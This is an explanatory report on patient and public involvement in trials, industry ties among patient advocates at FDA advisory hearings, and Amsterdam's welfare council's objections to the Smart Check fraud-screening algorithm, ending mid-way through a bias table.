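A patient panel is a group of people who have the condition a trial is studying, or who care for someone with it. Before the research team writes the protocol, members can say which questions matter to them and which outcomes the trial should measure. For instance, doctors might plan to track a blood test result when patients care more about being able to climb stairs. Members can also rewrite the leaflet that invites people to take part, or warn that weekday hospital visits will exclude anyone who cannot leave work. Some patients also join the trial's steering committee or the research team.

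In Britain this work is called patient and public involvement. Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention*, give two arguments for it. People who are affected by research, or pay for it, should have a say in it, and their involvement should make the research better and more efficient. Crocker and colleagues expect the second argument to be more persuasive to trial researchers and funders, who are used to judging by numbers. Efficiency is a problem for them, since only 56% of trials in one large British funding programme recruit as many people as they first planned.

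The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a British public funder, has promoted public involvement in research since its creation in 2006. According to *Evaluating Process and Outcomes of Public Involvement* (2025), many British funders have moved from encouraging it to requiring it in applications for applied health research. In the United States, the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) involves patients in shaping its research agenda. Boivin, Richards and colleagues, some of them PCORI staff, argue in *Evaluating patient and public involvement in research* that people who are serious about involvement should be just as serious about evaluating it.

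### How many more people enrol

Crocker and colleagues found 26 studies that compared recruitment or retention with and without patient involvement. Retention means keeping participants in a trial once they have joined. The reviewers could combine enrolment figures from 19 studies, covering 178,921 people, and retention figures from five.

They reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of enrolling are the number of people who join divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio is the odds with patient involvement divided by the odds without it. A ratio above 1 means that people were more likely to join, or to stay, when patients were involved.

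| Analysis | Studies | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment, randomised studies only | 7 | 1.16 | 1.01 to 1.34 |
| Enrolment, all studies | 19 | 1.87 | 1.25 to 2.80 |
| Enrolment, someone involved had the condition or cared for a person with it | 12 | 3.14 | 1.89 to 5.22 |
| Enrolment, nobody involved was known to have this experience | 7 | 1.07 | 0.74 to 1.53 |
| Retention, randomised studies only | 3 | 1.16 | 0.33 to 4.14 |

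The first row is the most reliable. If a team invites 1,000 patients and 100 would normally join, which is about average for these studies, the odds of joining are 100 divided by 900, or 0.111. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.16 gives 0.129. Dividing that by one plus itself, 1.129, converts the odds back to a proportion of 0.114, or 114 people. Involvement would bring in about 14 extra participants, with a confidence interval from one to 30. The gain depends on how many would normally join. If 500 of the 1,000 would, the same odds ratio means about 37 more.

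The average for all 19 studies is larger but much less trustworthy, because Crocker and colleagues judged all 12 non-randomised studies to be at serious or critical risk of bias and the results varied enormously. Churches were involved in both the highest and lowest results. In Arizona, Catholic church partners designed and helped run their own recruitment for a diabetes prevention programme among Mexican Americans, and the odds of enrolling were 13 times higher than with the researchers' methods. In Michigan, churches tried to recruit African Americans with diabetes, and the odds of enrolling were less than half those achieved through the health system. The Michigan researchers suspected that people did not want their congregation to know about their illness.

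The finding on lived experience supports the idea that patients know things other lay people do not. But of the 11 study characteristics the reviewers listed for comparison, this was the only one with a statistically significant difference. With 11 independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in five. The reviewers also assumed that nobody had lived experience if a study's authors did not mention it or answer their questions. A trial team would still be sensible to choose patients over other volunteers, but it should not expect that choice to triple its odds.

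The retention result is compatible with a large benefit or a large loss. One randomised study, in Alabama, found a clear improvement. Community members mentored women in a trial on abnormal cervical smears, and the women's odds of attending every follow-up visit were 2.5 times higher. The mentors did not advise on the trial's design.

### What the studies counted as involvement

Many studies changed several things at once. In a Glasgow cancer study, one group received the standard written information and the other also received an audiovisual presentation. Two cancer patients had contributed to the presentation, but professionals led its development and an actress presented it. If more people had enrolled after watching it, researchers could not have told whether the increase was due to the patients' contributions, the actress or the audiovisual format.

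Fourteen of the 19 enrolment studies included other components like these. When Crocker and colleagues excluded the mixed interventions, the odds ratio rose to 2.70, but only six interventions remained and the confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 8.84. Only one of the randomised enrolment studies tested patient involvement by itself.

The reviewers also defined involvement broadly enough to include a study in which researchers asked women who were already in a large health project to recruit their husbands to a cancer prevention trial. This worked better than mass mailing and cost $59 per participant instead of $259. But it was closer to the recruiting that some community advisory boards do than to advice, because the women had no evident say in what the trial would involve.

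Standing panels hardly feature in this evidence. Ten of the 19 enrolment studies involved people only once, for instance in a focus group, and three involved them from time to time, as with an advisory group. A San Francisco study of depression in older people did have an advisory board, which regularly discussed all the recruitment and study procedures. The study found no clear effect on enrolment, and Crocker and colleagues gave it their worst rating for bias. None of the 26 studies tested the effect of patients helping to choose the research question or design the trial, where a panel might have the most influence.

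### Experiments with leaflets and consent forms

The one randomised enrolment study that isolated the effect of patient involvement was part of a trial of exercise and talking therapy for American veterans with Gulf War illnesses. Guarino, Elbourne and colleagues (2006), in *Consumer involvement in consent document development*, randomly assigned 20 medical centres to use either the investigators' consent form or a version revised by a group of veterans. The 1,092 participants then rated their understanding of the trial on a scale from 0 to 1.

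The two groups' averages never differed by more than about 0.02. Satisfaction, refusals and adherence to the protocol did not differ significantly either. The veterans had not suggested dramatic changes, so the experiment tested only a light edit of one document. They may still have had useful things to say about the trial. Guarino and colleagues tried to measure participants' understanding, which matters for protecting them, but the measure is weak because people may believe they understand a form when they do not.

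A newer experiment made bigger changes to a leaflet. In *Can a Public and Patient Involvement (PPI) Informed Participant Information Leaflet (PIL)*, O'Neill, Knapp and colleagues (2025) asked 16 survivors of cancers such as oesophageal cancer to improve the leaflet for a Dublin rehabilitation trial. One woman said she would "run a mile" from the trial's long medical title. The survivors wanted the short name first, numbered sections, more colour, the key facts on the first page and more emphasis on the possible benefits of taking part.

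Of the people who received the new leaflet, 30.7% joined, compared with 26.6% of those who received the standard one. With only 307 people in the experiment, chance could easily explain the difference (odds ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.01). Retention was no better, and both groups gave the leaflets the same average score, 29.1 out of 36, for how well they helped people decide.

A larger sample suggests that testing and improving leaflets has very little effect on recruitment. Parker, Mongelli and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies to improve recruitment to randomised trials*, combined six British studies of leaflets that researchers had tested on members of the target population and then improved. Among 27,805 people, about 7% joined with either version. The reviewers estimated the difference at between zero and one percentage point, with high confidence. Crocker's odds ratio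 of 1.16 would add about one percentage point here, at the very top of that range. Parker and colleagues also found little or no effect in two studies of leaflets developed with user feedback.

Recruitment is a poor reason to set up a patient panel, at least if the panel's main job will be to edit leaflets. A team that only wants more participants can telephone people instead. In two studies reviewed by Parker and colleagues, calling people who had not answered a postal invitation raised recruitment from about 6% to 12%.

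Patients may also join more readily when they know that other patients helped plan the trial. In a survey, 44% of the British public said this would make them more likely to take part. Hughes-Morley, Hann and colleagues tested the idea in *The impact of advertising patient and public involvement on trial recruitment* (2016), using a trial that trained mental health staff to involve patients in planning their care. The trial had award-winning patient involvement, including a patient or carer who helped apply for the funding and sat on the management team.

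The researchers held a workshop with patients, carers and others to design a leaflet about patient and carer involvement in the trial. It had photographs of a patient and a carer who had worked on the trial, with quotations from both. The researchers then randomly assigned 34 community mental health teams, whose 8,182 patients received the usual invitation either alone or with the leaflet. In the leaflet group, 4% enrolled without a telephone reminder, compared with 5.3% of the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.07), so the leaflet may have reduced recruitment somewhat but is very unlikely to have increased it much.

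Perhaps few people read the advertising. Some patients who discussed the result with the researchers thought stigma about mental illness had put readers off, and others said the people in the photographs did not look like them. Patients had helped plan the trial that both groups were invited to join, so the experiment tested the advertising and cannot show whether the involvement itself improved the trial.

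### An experiment on a decision

Only one of these experiments measured whether patients changed a decision, and it took place outside clinical trials. In a region of Quebec, the health authority required six local health centres to set priorities for improving chronic disease care. Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues randomly chose three centres to do this with patients and three to do it with professionals alone (*Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement*, 2014). The centres' choices went into their financial accountability contracts with the authority.

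Local recruitment teams, which included health managers and a patient, looked for possible members. A research assistant then selected patients at random within groups that balanced age, sex, income and health. First, 83 patients from all six communities spent a day discussing their care, and each voted for five priorities from a list of 37. In the three communities with patient involvement, professionals saw the results of the vote, and 17 of the patients joined 44 professionals for two days of discussion. The patients received $100 a day, and an expert moderator ran the meetings.

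Boivin and colleagues measured how closely patients' and professionals' rankings matched, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). With patients involved, the score rose from 0.27 to 0.69. Without them, it barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. The difference between these changes is 0.41 points on the scale, although the researchers call it a 41% increase in agreement.

Agreement alone would be a poor measure of patients' influence, because it also rises when patients give in. Patients had wanted respect and empathy to be a priority, but many dropped it when professionals showed little interest. Professionals changed their priorities too, and came to favour timely appointments with a primary care provider. This was the patients' second priority, and no professional chose it in the communities without patient involvement. The final lists put more weight on access to care and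 on helping patients look after themselves, and less on the technical treatment of single diseases.

This is strong evidence of influence, though on the four-grade scale it counts as a changed detail, since the centres had to choose priorities anyway. Involvement added 17% to the cost of the process and 10% to the time needed to agree. The result applies to the combination of preparation, payment, skilled moderation and several patients taking part. A committee that adds one unprepared patient cannot assume it will get the same effect.

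Nobody knows whether care improved after the Quebec experiment. *The impact of patient advisors on healthcare outcomes*, a systematic review, calls the experiment the most rigorous study it found, but notes that the experiment could not assess whether local officials would act on the priorities.

### Does faster recruitment help patients?

Better enrolment serves the host first, but patients can also gain from it. A patient partner who worked with Crocker and colleagues argued that "a trial that recruits more quickly will ultimately benefit patients more quickly". The British RECOVERY trial, which showed that the steroid dexamethasone was an effective treatment for COVID-19, is one example. Parker and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 3,000 more people would have lived if the trial had recruited 50% of eligible patients instead of the typical 15%, because doctors would have had the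 answer sooner. A trial that recruits too few people may also expose them to risk without answering its question.

This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses recruitment as the researchers' private concern, but it assumes that the trial addresses a worthwhile question and treats its participants fairly, which enrolment figures cannot show. The participants take the risks, but the benefits often go to future patients. Crocker and colleagues warn that higher enrolment does not rule out patients feeling pressured to join.

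The Dublin leaflet illustrates the problem. Twelve of the 16 survivors had already completed the researchers' own rehabilitation programme, and the group asked for the leaflet to put more emphasis on the programme's benefits. That may have been fair, since they knew the programme. But if the new leaflet had oversold the trial and more people had joined, it would have counted as a success on the main measure. A leaflet that informs people well can also count as a failure. Hughes-Morley and colleagues note that some readers may have declined because they understood the trial better, which would be "a good decision for the patient, but a bad outcome for the trial".

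An experiment to test whether a patient panel checks researchers as well as helping them would have to measure changes to the protocol. Researchers could randomly assign draft protocols to early review by a panel, then compare the final versions for changes in risks, visits, outcomes and care after the trial. They would also need to count the trials that never started, because early patient involvement sometimes leads researchers to abandon a trial, according to Crocker and colleagues.

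Because some funders require patient involvement, it is harder to find trials without it to use as a comparison group. Researchers could still vary when a panel first sees the protocol, or whether the trial team must answer its objections in writing.

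## Patient organisations, drug companies and the US drug regulator

After a drug's trials, patients can still try to influence its fate by appealing to the regulator that decides whether it can be sold, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Approval can be worth a billion dollars to a company, so the company has good reason to help patients who are seeking it too. An organisation that accepts this help may continue to speak for patients or may come to serve the company.

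### How patients reach the FDA

The FDA takes difficult applications to advisory committees made up mostly of outside scientists. The committees discuss the evidence in public and usually vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote, but it usually does. From 2010 to 2021, the agency's action matched the committee's recommendation 262 times out of 298, according to a count the researcher Leah Rand cites in the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?* (2025).

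Two members of a typical FDA drug advisory committee represent the public. The law requires a consumer representative, and since 1991 the FDA has also appointed a patient representative, who has the disease under discussion or cares for someone with it. Both vote alongside the scientists, which members of community advisory boards almost never do. The FDA does not have to follow the committee's vote.

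Other patients can speak at the open public hearing, a part of the meeting in which anyone with relevant views may ask for time. Patients and their organisations also campaign outside the meeting, through petitions, the press and members of Congress.

### Company money in patient organisations

Two American studies from 2017 measured how many patient organisations take money from companies. *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy, Carniol and colleagues, 2017) examined the tax records, annual reports and websites of the largest national groups. The bioethicist Susannah Rose and her team surveyed a wider range of groups, most of them much smaller, and her employer, Cleveland Clinic (2017), published a summary.

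| | Largest groups | Wider survey |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 104 groups with revenue of at least $7.5 million | 289 groups that replied, out of 439 |
| Share taking company money | At least 83% | 67% |
| Which companies | Drug, device and biotechnology | Any for-profit company |
| Typical amounts | At least $1 million a year for 23 of the 59 groups that published amounts | A median of $50,000, where median revenue was $299,000 |

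Only one of the 104 large groups stated that it took no industry money. Thirty-six percent had a current executive of a drug, device or biotechnology company on the governing board, and 12% had one in a leading position, such as chair. These are minimum figures, because McCoy and colleagues could count only what the groups disclosed.

In Rose's survey, only 12% of the groups with industry funding got more than half their income from it, according to The Scientist's *Study*. Only 8% of group leaders reported feeling pressure to align their positions with a donor's interests. This is somewhat reassuring, but leaders may be reluctant to admit to pressure, and those who already agree with a donor won't feel any. The Arthritis Foundation, a large American group, told Reuters Health that its corporate partners "do not shape our agenda or advocacy efforts", as The Rheumatologist reports.

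Neither study compared what the groups said in public with who paid them, so the studies show how common conflicts of interest are but not how often they influenced anyone.

Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, identified the patient and consumer representatives at 234 voting committee meetings between 2013 and 2022, then looked up the donors to each organisation in which a representative was active that year. At 38% of meetings, at least one representative was active in an organisation that received drug company funding. At 11%, the organisation had received money from the company whose drug the committee was reviewing.

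Representatives often did not mention these ties at the meeting. The FDA may have known about some of them, since members must report relationships that could make them look biased. But the relevant part of the disclosure form, headed "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form and does not mention organisations, so a volunteer on the board of a patient charity could fill it in honestly and leave the charity out.

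### Who speaks at the hearings

Rand and her colleagues read the minutes and transcripts of 161 meetings on drug approvals from 2015 to 2023, which contained 1,481 testimonies. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory* summarises the results. Speakers supported approval in 82% of testimonies and disclosed a conflict of interest in 43%. Those with a conflict were 11% more likely to support the drug.

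The conflicts were often small. Among patients and relatives, 44% disclosed one, mostly for travel. Rand points out that few patients can afford to fly to Maryland for a weekday afternoon, so the company pays. Few people would praise a useless drug in return for a plane ticket, which is a modest benefit like the meeting payments on the Thai border board. A company's ability to choose whom to fly in is a larger problem.

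Among patients who had taken the drug, and their relatives, 99% wanted the FDA to approve it. Selection would help explain this figure, the most lopsided in the study, because hardly any drug satisfies 99% of the people who take it. People who felt no benefit, or who left the trial because of side effects, have less reason to attend and nobody to pay for their travel. The main opponents were public health advocates whose organisations do not represent a particular disease, and 72% of their testimonies were against approval.

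Conflicts are less common at some committees. McCoy led another study of 112 speakers at 15 meetings on pain drugs, and MDedge reports that nearly a quarter had a conflict, about a fifth of them undisclosed. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, covers 137 public presentations at 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids. In 109 of these presentations, the speaker made a statement about financial interests, and most said they had none. The FDA encourages these statements but cannot check speakers who don't make one.

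### Flibanserin: a campaign the company set up

Flibanserin, sold as Addyi, is a daily pill for women distressed by a lack of sexual desire. Its first developer had tested it as an antidepressant. In 2010 an FDA committee voted 10 to 1 that the data did not show it worked, and unanimously found its side effects unacceptable. Sprout Pharmaceuticals bought the drug and reapplied in 2013 with data from a third large trial, but the FDA again refused to approve it.

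Sprout then helped create and fund the campaign Even the Score, which presented the refusals as sex discrimination. The campaign argued that men had 26 drugs for sexual problems and women had none. The Hastings Center's *The Score is Even*, by three critics of drug marketing, puts the true count at about eight for men and three for women. It also says that a public relations firm hired by Sprout built the campaign, recruited two well-known figures from women's health policy, and paid consumer groups to join. Members included the National Organization for Women and the National Consumers League.

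The campaign's website disclosed Sprout's sponsorship, listing the company below the logos of the non-profit members, according to an article reproduced in the National Center for Health Research's *The ‘Grassroots Campaign’ for ‘Female Viagra’ Was Actually Funded by Its Manufacturer*. Someone who saw only the petition or the parodies of Viagra advertisements would probably not have known about the sponsorship.

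Medical Xpress (2015) reported that more than 30 members of the public urged approval at the committee's hearing in June 2015. One woman said she was missing her son's first birthday to be there. Sprout had paid for her journey from Indiana, according to MediaPost's *FDA Panel Recommends Approval For Controversial Female Libido Pill*. The committee voted 18 to 6 for approval, on condition that the company adopt a risk management plan. The FDA approved the drug on 18 August, and two days later Valeant agreed to buy Sprout for $1 billion.

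The campaign's contribution is hard to judge. ISSWSH (2016), a professional society for women's sexual health, argues that the committee changed its mind because Sprout had supplied the extra safety studies the FDA had asked for. The new data were real, and the committee's conditions suggest that it took the risks seriously. But Sprout's chief executive attributed the likely approval to "a change in the conversation" that put patients at the centre. She had a motive to flatter her supporters, though a company would normally prefer to credit its science.

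The benefit was small. In one trial, 45% of women on flibanserin reported a meaningful improvement, against 35% on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch. So of every 45 women who improved on the drug, about 35 would probably have improved on placebo too. A woman could sincerely tell the committee that the pill had saved her marriage and be mistaken about the cause. Unpaid witnesses can make this mistake as easily as paid ones, which is why regulators rely on trials.

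Later evidence has not settled whether flibanserin works. *Sexual Health in Menopause* cites a pooled analysis of three trials that found more desire and less distress, while *Women and Men’s Perspectives on the Factors Related to Women’s Dyadic Sexual* cites a meta-analysis of ten trials that found no significant difference from placebo. The drug can also cause low blood pressure and fainting, especially with alcohol. The Pink Sheet's *Sprout's Flibanserin Gets Reluctant Nod From FDA Panel, But REMS Needed* (2015) links to a later report that the FDA refused Sprout's request to remove the most prominent warning from the label. By May 2016, doctors were writing only about 1,000 prescriptions a month.

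### Eteplirsen: families and a trial of 12 boys

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres. Most need a wheelchair by their early teens, and the disease shortens their lives by decades. Sarepta Therapeutics designed the drug eteplirsen to make cells skip part of the dystrophin gene's instructions and produce a shortened form of the protein. The drug suits about 13% of patients.

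Sarepta's main trial enrolled 12 boys. Four received a placebo for the first 24 weeks, and then all 12 took the drug. The company compared how far they could walk in six minutes with the distances recorded for untreated boys. The FDA's reviewers distrusted this comparison because the distance depends partly on effort and encouragement, and these boys and their parents knew they were getting the drug.

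Dozens of patients, parents and doctors spoke at the committee's hearing in April 2016, nearly all in favour. Parents described sons who could still open a bottle or climb into a car at an age when the parents had expected them to lose these abilities. The committee was sympathetic but voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the trial did not provide substantial evidence of effectiveness. It also rejected, by 7 to 6, the case for accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant when a laboratory measure, here dystrophin, is reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

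In September 2016 the FDA granted accelerated approval anyway. According to the drug's US label, average dystrophin in 12 boys from a second study rose from 0.16% of the healthy level to 0.44% after 48 weeks. The agency's scientific reviewers thought the increase was too small to matter. Janet Woodcock, the head of its drug centre, overruled them, and the commissioner let her decision stand after an internal appeal.

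If the families brought this about, they achieved the highest grade on the four-grade scale, against the committee's advice. But Woodcock's formal reason was the dystrophin result, and records of the internal dispute show that she had also raised Sarepta's need for money to develop related drugs. The records don't show what she would have decided if no families had come to the hearing.

The FDA required Sarepta to run another randomised trial and report by 2021, but the trial had not finished when the deadline passed. European regulators refused to approve eteplirsen in 2018 because they considered the evidence insufficient. Later comparisons with untreated boys suggest that the ability to walk declines more slowly in boys on the drug, but nobody assigned the boys at random, and families who get a new drug may also get better care. The drug cost roughly $300,000 a year per patient when it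 went on sale.

### The case for the patients

A boy who will lose the ability to walk within two years cannot wait four years for a better trial. His parents may rationally accept a risk that a healthy person would refuse, and they know better than a statistician what another year of walking is worth. Regulators also tend to hear more about harmful drugs they approved than about useful drugs they delayed, and patients who speak at hearings correct this imbalance.

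This is a strong argument about risk, but it is less relevant to whether a drug works at all, which was the main doubt about eteplirsen. A family could reasonably try a drug with, say, a one in five chance of helping if the side effects were mild. But approval also affects other people. Insurers pay for the drug, and a company that can already sell it has less reason to hurry the trial that would show future families whether it works.

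Patient organisations can also defend taking company money on the grounds that they need funding from somewhere. *The challenge of sarcomas*, written from the standpoint of patient groups, says that government grants are small where they exist and that industry is the largest source of funds. It recommends having several funders, stating openly that none of them controls the group's position, and not spending a company's grant on work related to that company's products. A donation also doesn't show that a company bought a group's opinion. Companies look for groups that already agree with them, so funded groups would tend to share their funders' views even if no group ever changed its mind.

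### Telling capture from a shared interest

Behaviour that patients' own interests don't explain would be evidence that drug companies influence patient organisations. A parent of a boy with Duchenne has good reason to want eteplirsen approved, regardless of who pays for the parent's travel, so campaigning for approval is weak evidence of influence. Defending a $300,000 price or opposing a rival's better drug would be stronger evidence, because parents have no reason of their own to want a costly drug or to see a better one fail.

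| What to look at | Points to capture | Points to a shared interest |
|---|---|---|
| Products | The group backs its funder's drug and ignores or opposes rivals | It judges drugs by the same standard, whoever makes them |
| Price | It says nothing, though its members struggle to pay | It presses its own funder to charge less |
| Timing | It takes up the cause when the money arrives and drops it when the money stops | It held the position earlier and keeps it afterwards |
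| Control | Company staff write its statements or sit on its board | Its members decide, and it has several funders |

Some evidence links drug industry funding to the positions patient organisations take. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes how the National Alliance on Mental Illness, which was heavily funded by the drug industry, opposed suicide warnings on antidepressants. That position protected its funders' sales, but psychiatrists with no such funding have also worried that the warnings deter people from treatment. *The Scientist* reports a more useful comparison across many groups, in which a Johns Hopkins team led by Caleb Alexander found industry-backed organisations less supportive of federal advice to limit opioid prescribing. Even this difference could reflect which groups the companies chose to fund, rather than an effect of the funding.

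*Association between commercial funding of Canadian patient groups and their views* examined submissions to the bodies that advise on public payment for drugs in Canada. It found that the large majority of groups had ties to the company whose drug was under review and liked the drug. Because so few groups were unfunded, the study could not determine whether funding caused the favourable views. It proposes excluding any group that a single company funds or that gets more than half its revenue from one company.

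A group's silence on drug prices is easier to observe, and McCoy and colleagues mention it as a common complaint against funded groups. It is at most weak evidence of a funder's influence, because a small charity may have no staff who understand drug pricing, or may fear that a public quarrel would delay access to a drug. The evidence is stronger if the group comments on every other obstacle its members face, such as slow approvals and insurers' refusals.

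Even the Score fails nearly every part of the test. It concentrated on getting a first drug approved, was funded by that drug's maker, Sprout, and stopped posting the day after the approval, although it had promised to stay "every step of the way". Sprout had been involved from the start, so the campaign had no earlier independence to lose and this was not, strictly speaking, capture. If the word applies at all, it applies better to the established women's organisations that joined, but they may have believed the argument about discrimination, which was not absurd. The three critics write that every advocacy group without drug company money opposed approval. However, the critics name only five such groups and were campaigners themselves.

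The Duchenne families compare much better, because they had wanted a treatment for decades before Sarepta had one to sell, and their sons stood to gain if it worked. Their organisations faced a harder test after the approval, when patients' interests diverged from the company's. Families then needed a lower price and a finished trial, and Sarepta had less reason to want either.

### The FDA's committees in 2025 and 2026

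In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from advisory committees wherever the law allowed. These members had no vote, and everyone knew whom they represented. The reform did not deal with the less visible ties of patient representatives, who can vote even when the applicant funds their charity. The public may never learn of that funding.

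The committees were also meeting less. Rand said in December 2025 that the administration had cancelled nearly all the meetings and instead convened special panels whose members had apparent intellectual conflicts on the administration's favourite subjects. FDA officials told GAO that such expert panels are not advisory committees and are not subject to the law governing those committees. The agency also closed its arthritis committee in 2025, according to Millman's *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees Frequently Tied to Pharma-Funded* (2026). If fewer committees meet, patients have fewer chances to vote or speak on the record, and campaigns directed at officials and politicians matter relatively more.

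Panel members can have conflicts of interest without taking money from a drug company. *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026) reported in June 2026 that promoters of several unapproved drugs would sit on a panel that would consider easing restrictions on them. The drugs are popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Someone who has built a reputation on promoting a treatment may find it as hard to vote against that treatment as someone with a grant from its maker.

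On 30 September 2026 the FDA began a national drive to recruit scientists and consumer representatives for its committees. FDA (2026) presents the drive as a way to bring in more of the public's views. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner who announced it, had replaced Makary in May and resigned effective 4 December. Bascom and Cooper (2026) report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that Sara Brenner will replace him. If the drive continues after he leaves, it will be under the agency's third leader of the year.

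New members will fill in the same disclosure form unless the FDA changes it. A 2012 law requires the agency to publish guidance on how it judges members' financial interests, and the GAO found in March 2026 that it still had not done so. Kanter and Mankowitz want the form to include an explicit question about advocacy organisations, and want the FDA to publish the authorisations it gives to members who might appear biased. FDA officials say government ethics rules generally forbid publishing those authorisations. The agency could still ask each patient representative to say at the start of the meeting which organisations they work with and whether the applicant funds those organisations.

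## Amsterdam's welfare council and the fraud-screening algorithm

The families who spoke at the FDA's hearings wanted the agency to approve a product, but in Amsterdam, representatives of people on welfare asked their city to drop one. The city was building Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), an algorithm to pick out welfare applications for investigation. In late 2021 it presented the plan to the Participation Council, a standing advisory group much like a CAB. In March 2022 the group advised the city to stop. The city changed the model, tested it on real applicants anyway, and gave it up in November 2023.

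### Who sat on the Participation Council

Gemeente Amsterdam's *Vaststellen van de Verordening op de Participatieraad* (2015), the city ordinance that set up the group, allowed it at most 15 members and reserved at least a third of the seats for welfare clients serving in their own right. Organisations that represented clients, including trade unions, could fill the rest with one seat each. The group nominated its own new members, and the city executive (the mayor and aldermen) appointed them. This gave members more say over who joined than the research centre in Tanzania gave its board.

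The city paid for everything, including a flat expense allowance for members, an annual grant, office space and a civil servant to act as secretary. Members who received welfare also depended on the city for their income, much as members of the Thai border board depended on their host for medical care. To protect them, the ordinance required the executive to ensure that clients who joined were not disadvantaged in their dealings with the welfare department.

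The Participation Council could advise on any welfare policy, whether or not anyone had asked. The executive had to consider the advice expressly, but the ordinance did not require it to follow the advice or give reasons for rejecting it.

### How Smart Check worked

Amsterdam's caseworkers read every welfare application and pass doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. Applicants may be waiting for money while they are investigated. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

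City staff began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace this first screening. They wanted fewer investigations, and wanted a larger share of them to find a real problem. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the city also hoped to keep people out of debt, because anyone who is overpaid has to return the money. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

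The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to find which features of an application tended to go with a problem. The version they tested used 15 data points, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and the developers tried to avoid data, such as postcodes, that could stand in for ethnicity. The model, an explainable boosting machine, calculates how much each data point adds to or subtracts from a risk score, so staff can see why a score is high. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model marked an application for investigation if it scored above 0.56.

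No one automatically lost their benefit because of a high score. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, describes three further steps. One employee checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

### The advice to stop

The first briefing covered the model's purpose, data, bias analysis and effect on staff's work, according to Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research website. Two more meetings followed. Members had reason to be wary because the Dutch government had resigned in January 2021 over a scandal in which officials, with the help of an algorithm, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, told the journalists, "We distrusted it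 from the start".

The Participation Council gave three reasons for its advice in March 2022. The city could address two of them by changing the model or being more open about it.

| Ground | What members objected to | What would meet the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Treating year of birth and similar facts as signs of fraud is discriminatory | Removing those variables and testing the results |
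| Disproportionate use of personal data | The city would process applicants' data to find a small percentage of irregular applications | Narrowing the screening or giving it up |
| Transparency and democratic control | The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without either | Publishing the model and letting elected politicians decide |

The first objection is mostly to a detail of the system, while the second is to its purpose. A model that never flagged an honest applicant and treated every group alike would have fully answered the complaint about bias. But the city would still have been scoring every applicant to catch a few, and members thought this went too far.

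One estimate is that about 3% of applications are fraudulent, which fits the city's own figures. Caseworkers flagged around 7% of cases, and more than half of the applicants investigated had done nothing wrong, so caseworkers found wrongdoing in less than 3.5% of all cases.

In its register entry, the city defended the algorithm as proportionate, arguing that a more accurate model would mean fewer needless investigations. This is a reasonable measure, but it counts only the people investigated, while the Participation Council was concerned about everyone whose data the city would process. The city could also have pointed out that caseworkers already read every application, and that until 2007 officials had visited every applicant at home. Compared with that, a score based on 15 data points does not look especially intrusive. Other advocates worried more about what would happen after a mistake.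 Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association said officers could "hide themselves behind digital walls".

Elected politicians should settle disputes about purpose, but the city council, which is elected and separate from the Participation Council, heard about the project only in March 2023, just before the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the city council was "being informed" and had no vote on the system. Her account supports the third ground.

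### Bias before and during the pilot

The developers used the advice to cut the number of variables and remove those that could introduce bias, including age. In May 2022 they ran the first model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, and it made the same calculation for its caseworkers.

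| Who did the screening | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| First model | Non-Dutch applicants 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged | Men 14% more likely |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Gap nearly gone | No correction attempted |
| Corrected model, live pilot | Dutch applicants more likely | Women 22% more likely |
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants more likely | Women more likely |

The first model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It did not use nationality, but other data points can carry much of the same information, so removing a sensitive variable does not guarantee equal results.

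To correct this, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those involving people with non-Western nationalities and more to those involving people with Western ones. They did the reverse for cases that had not deserved it. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

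The choice of measure also mattered. Lighthouse Reports gives figures for the first model that work out as follows for every 1,000 applicants in each group:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 530 | 346 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

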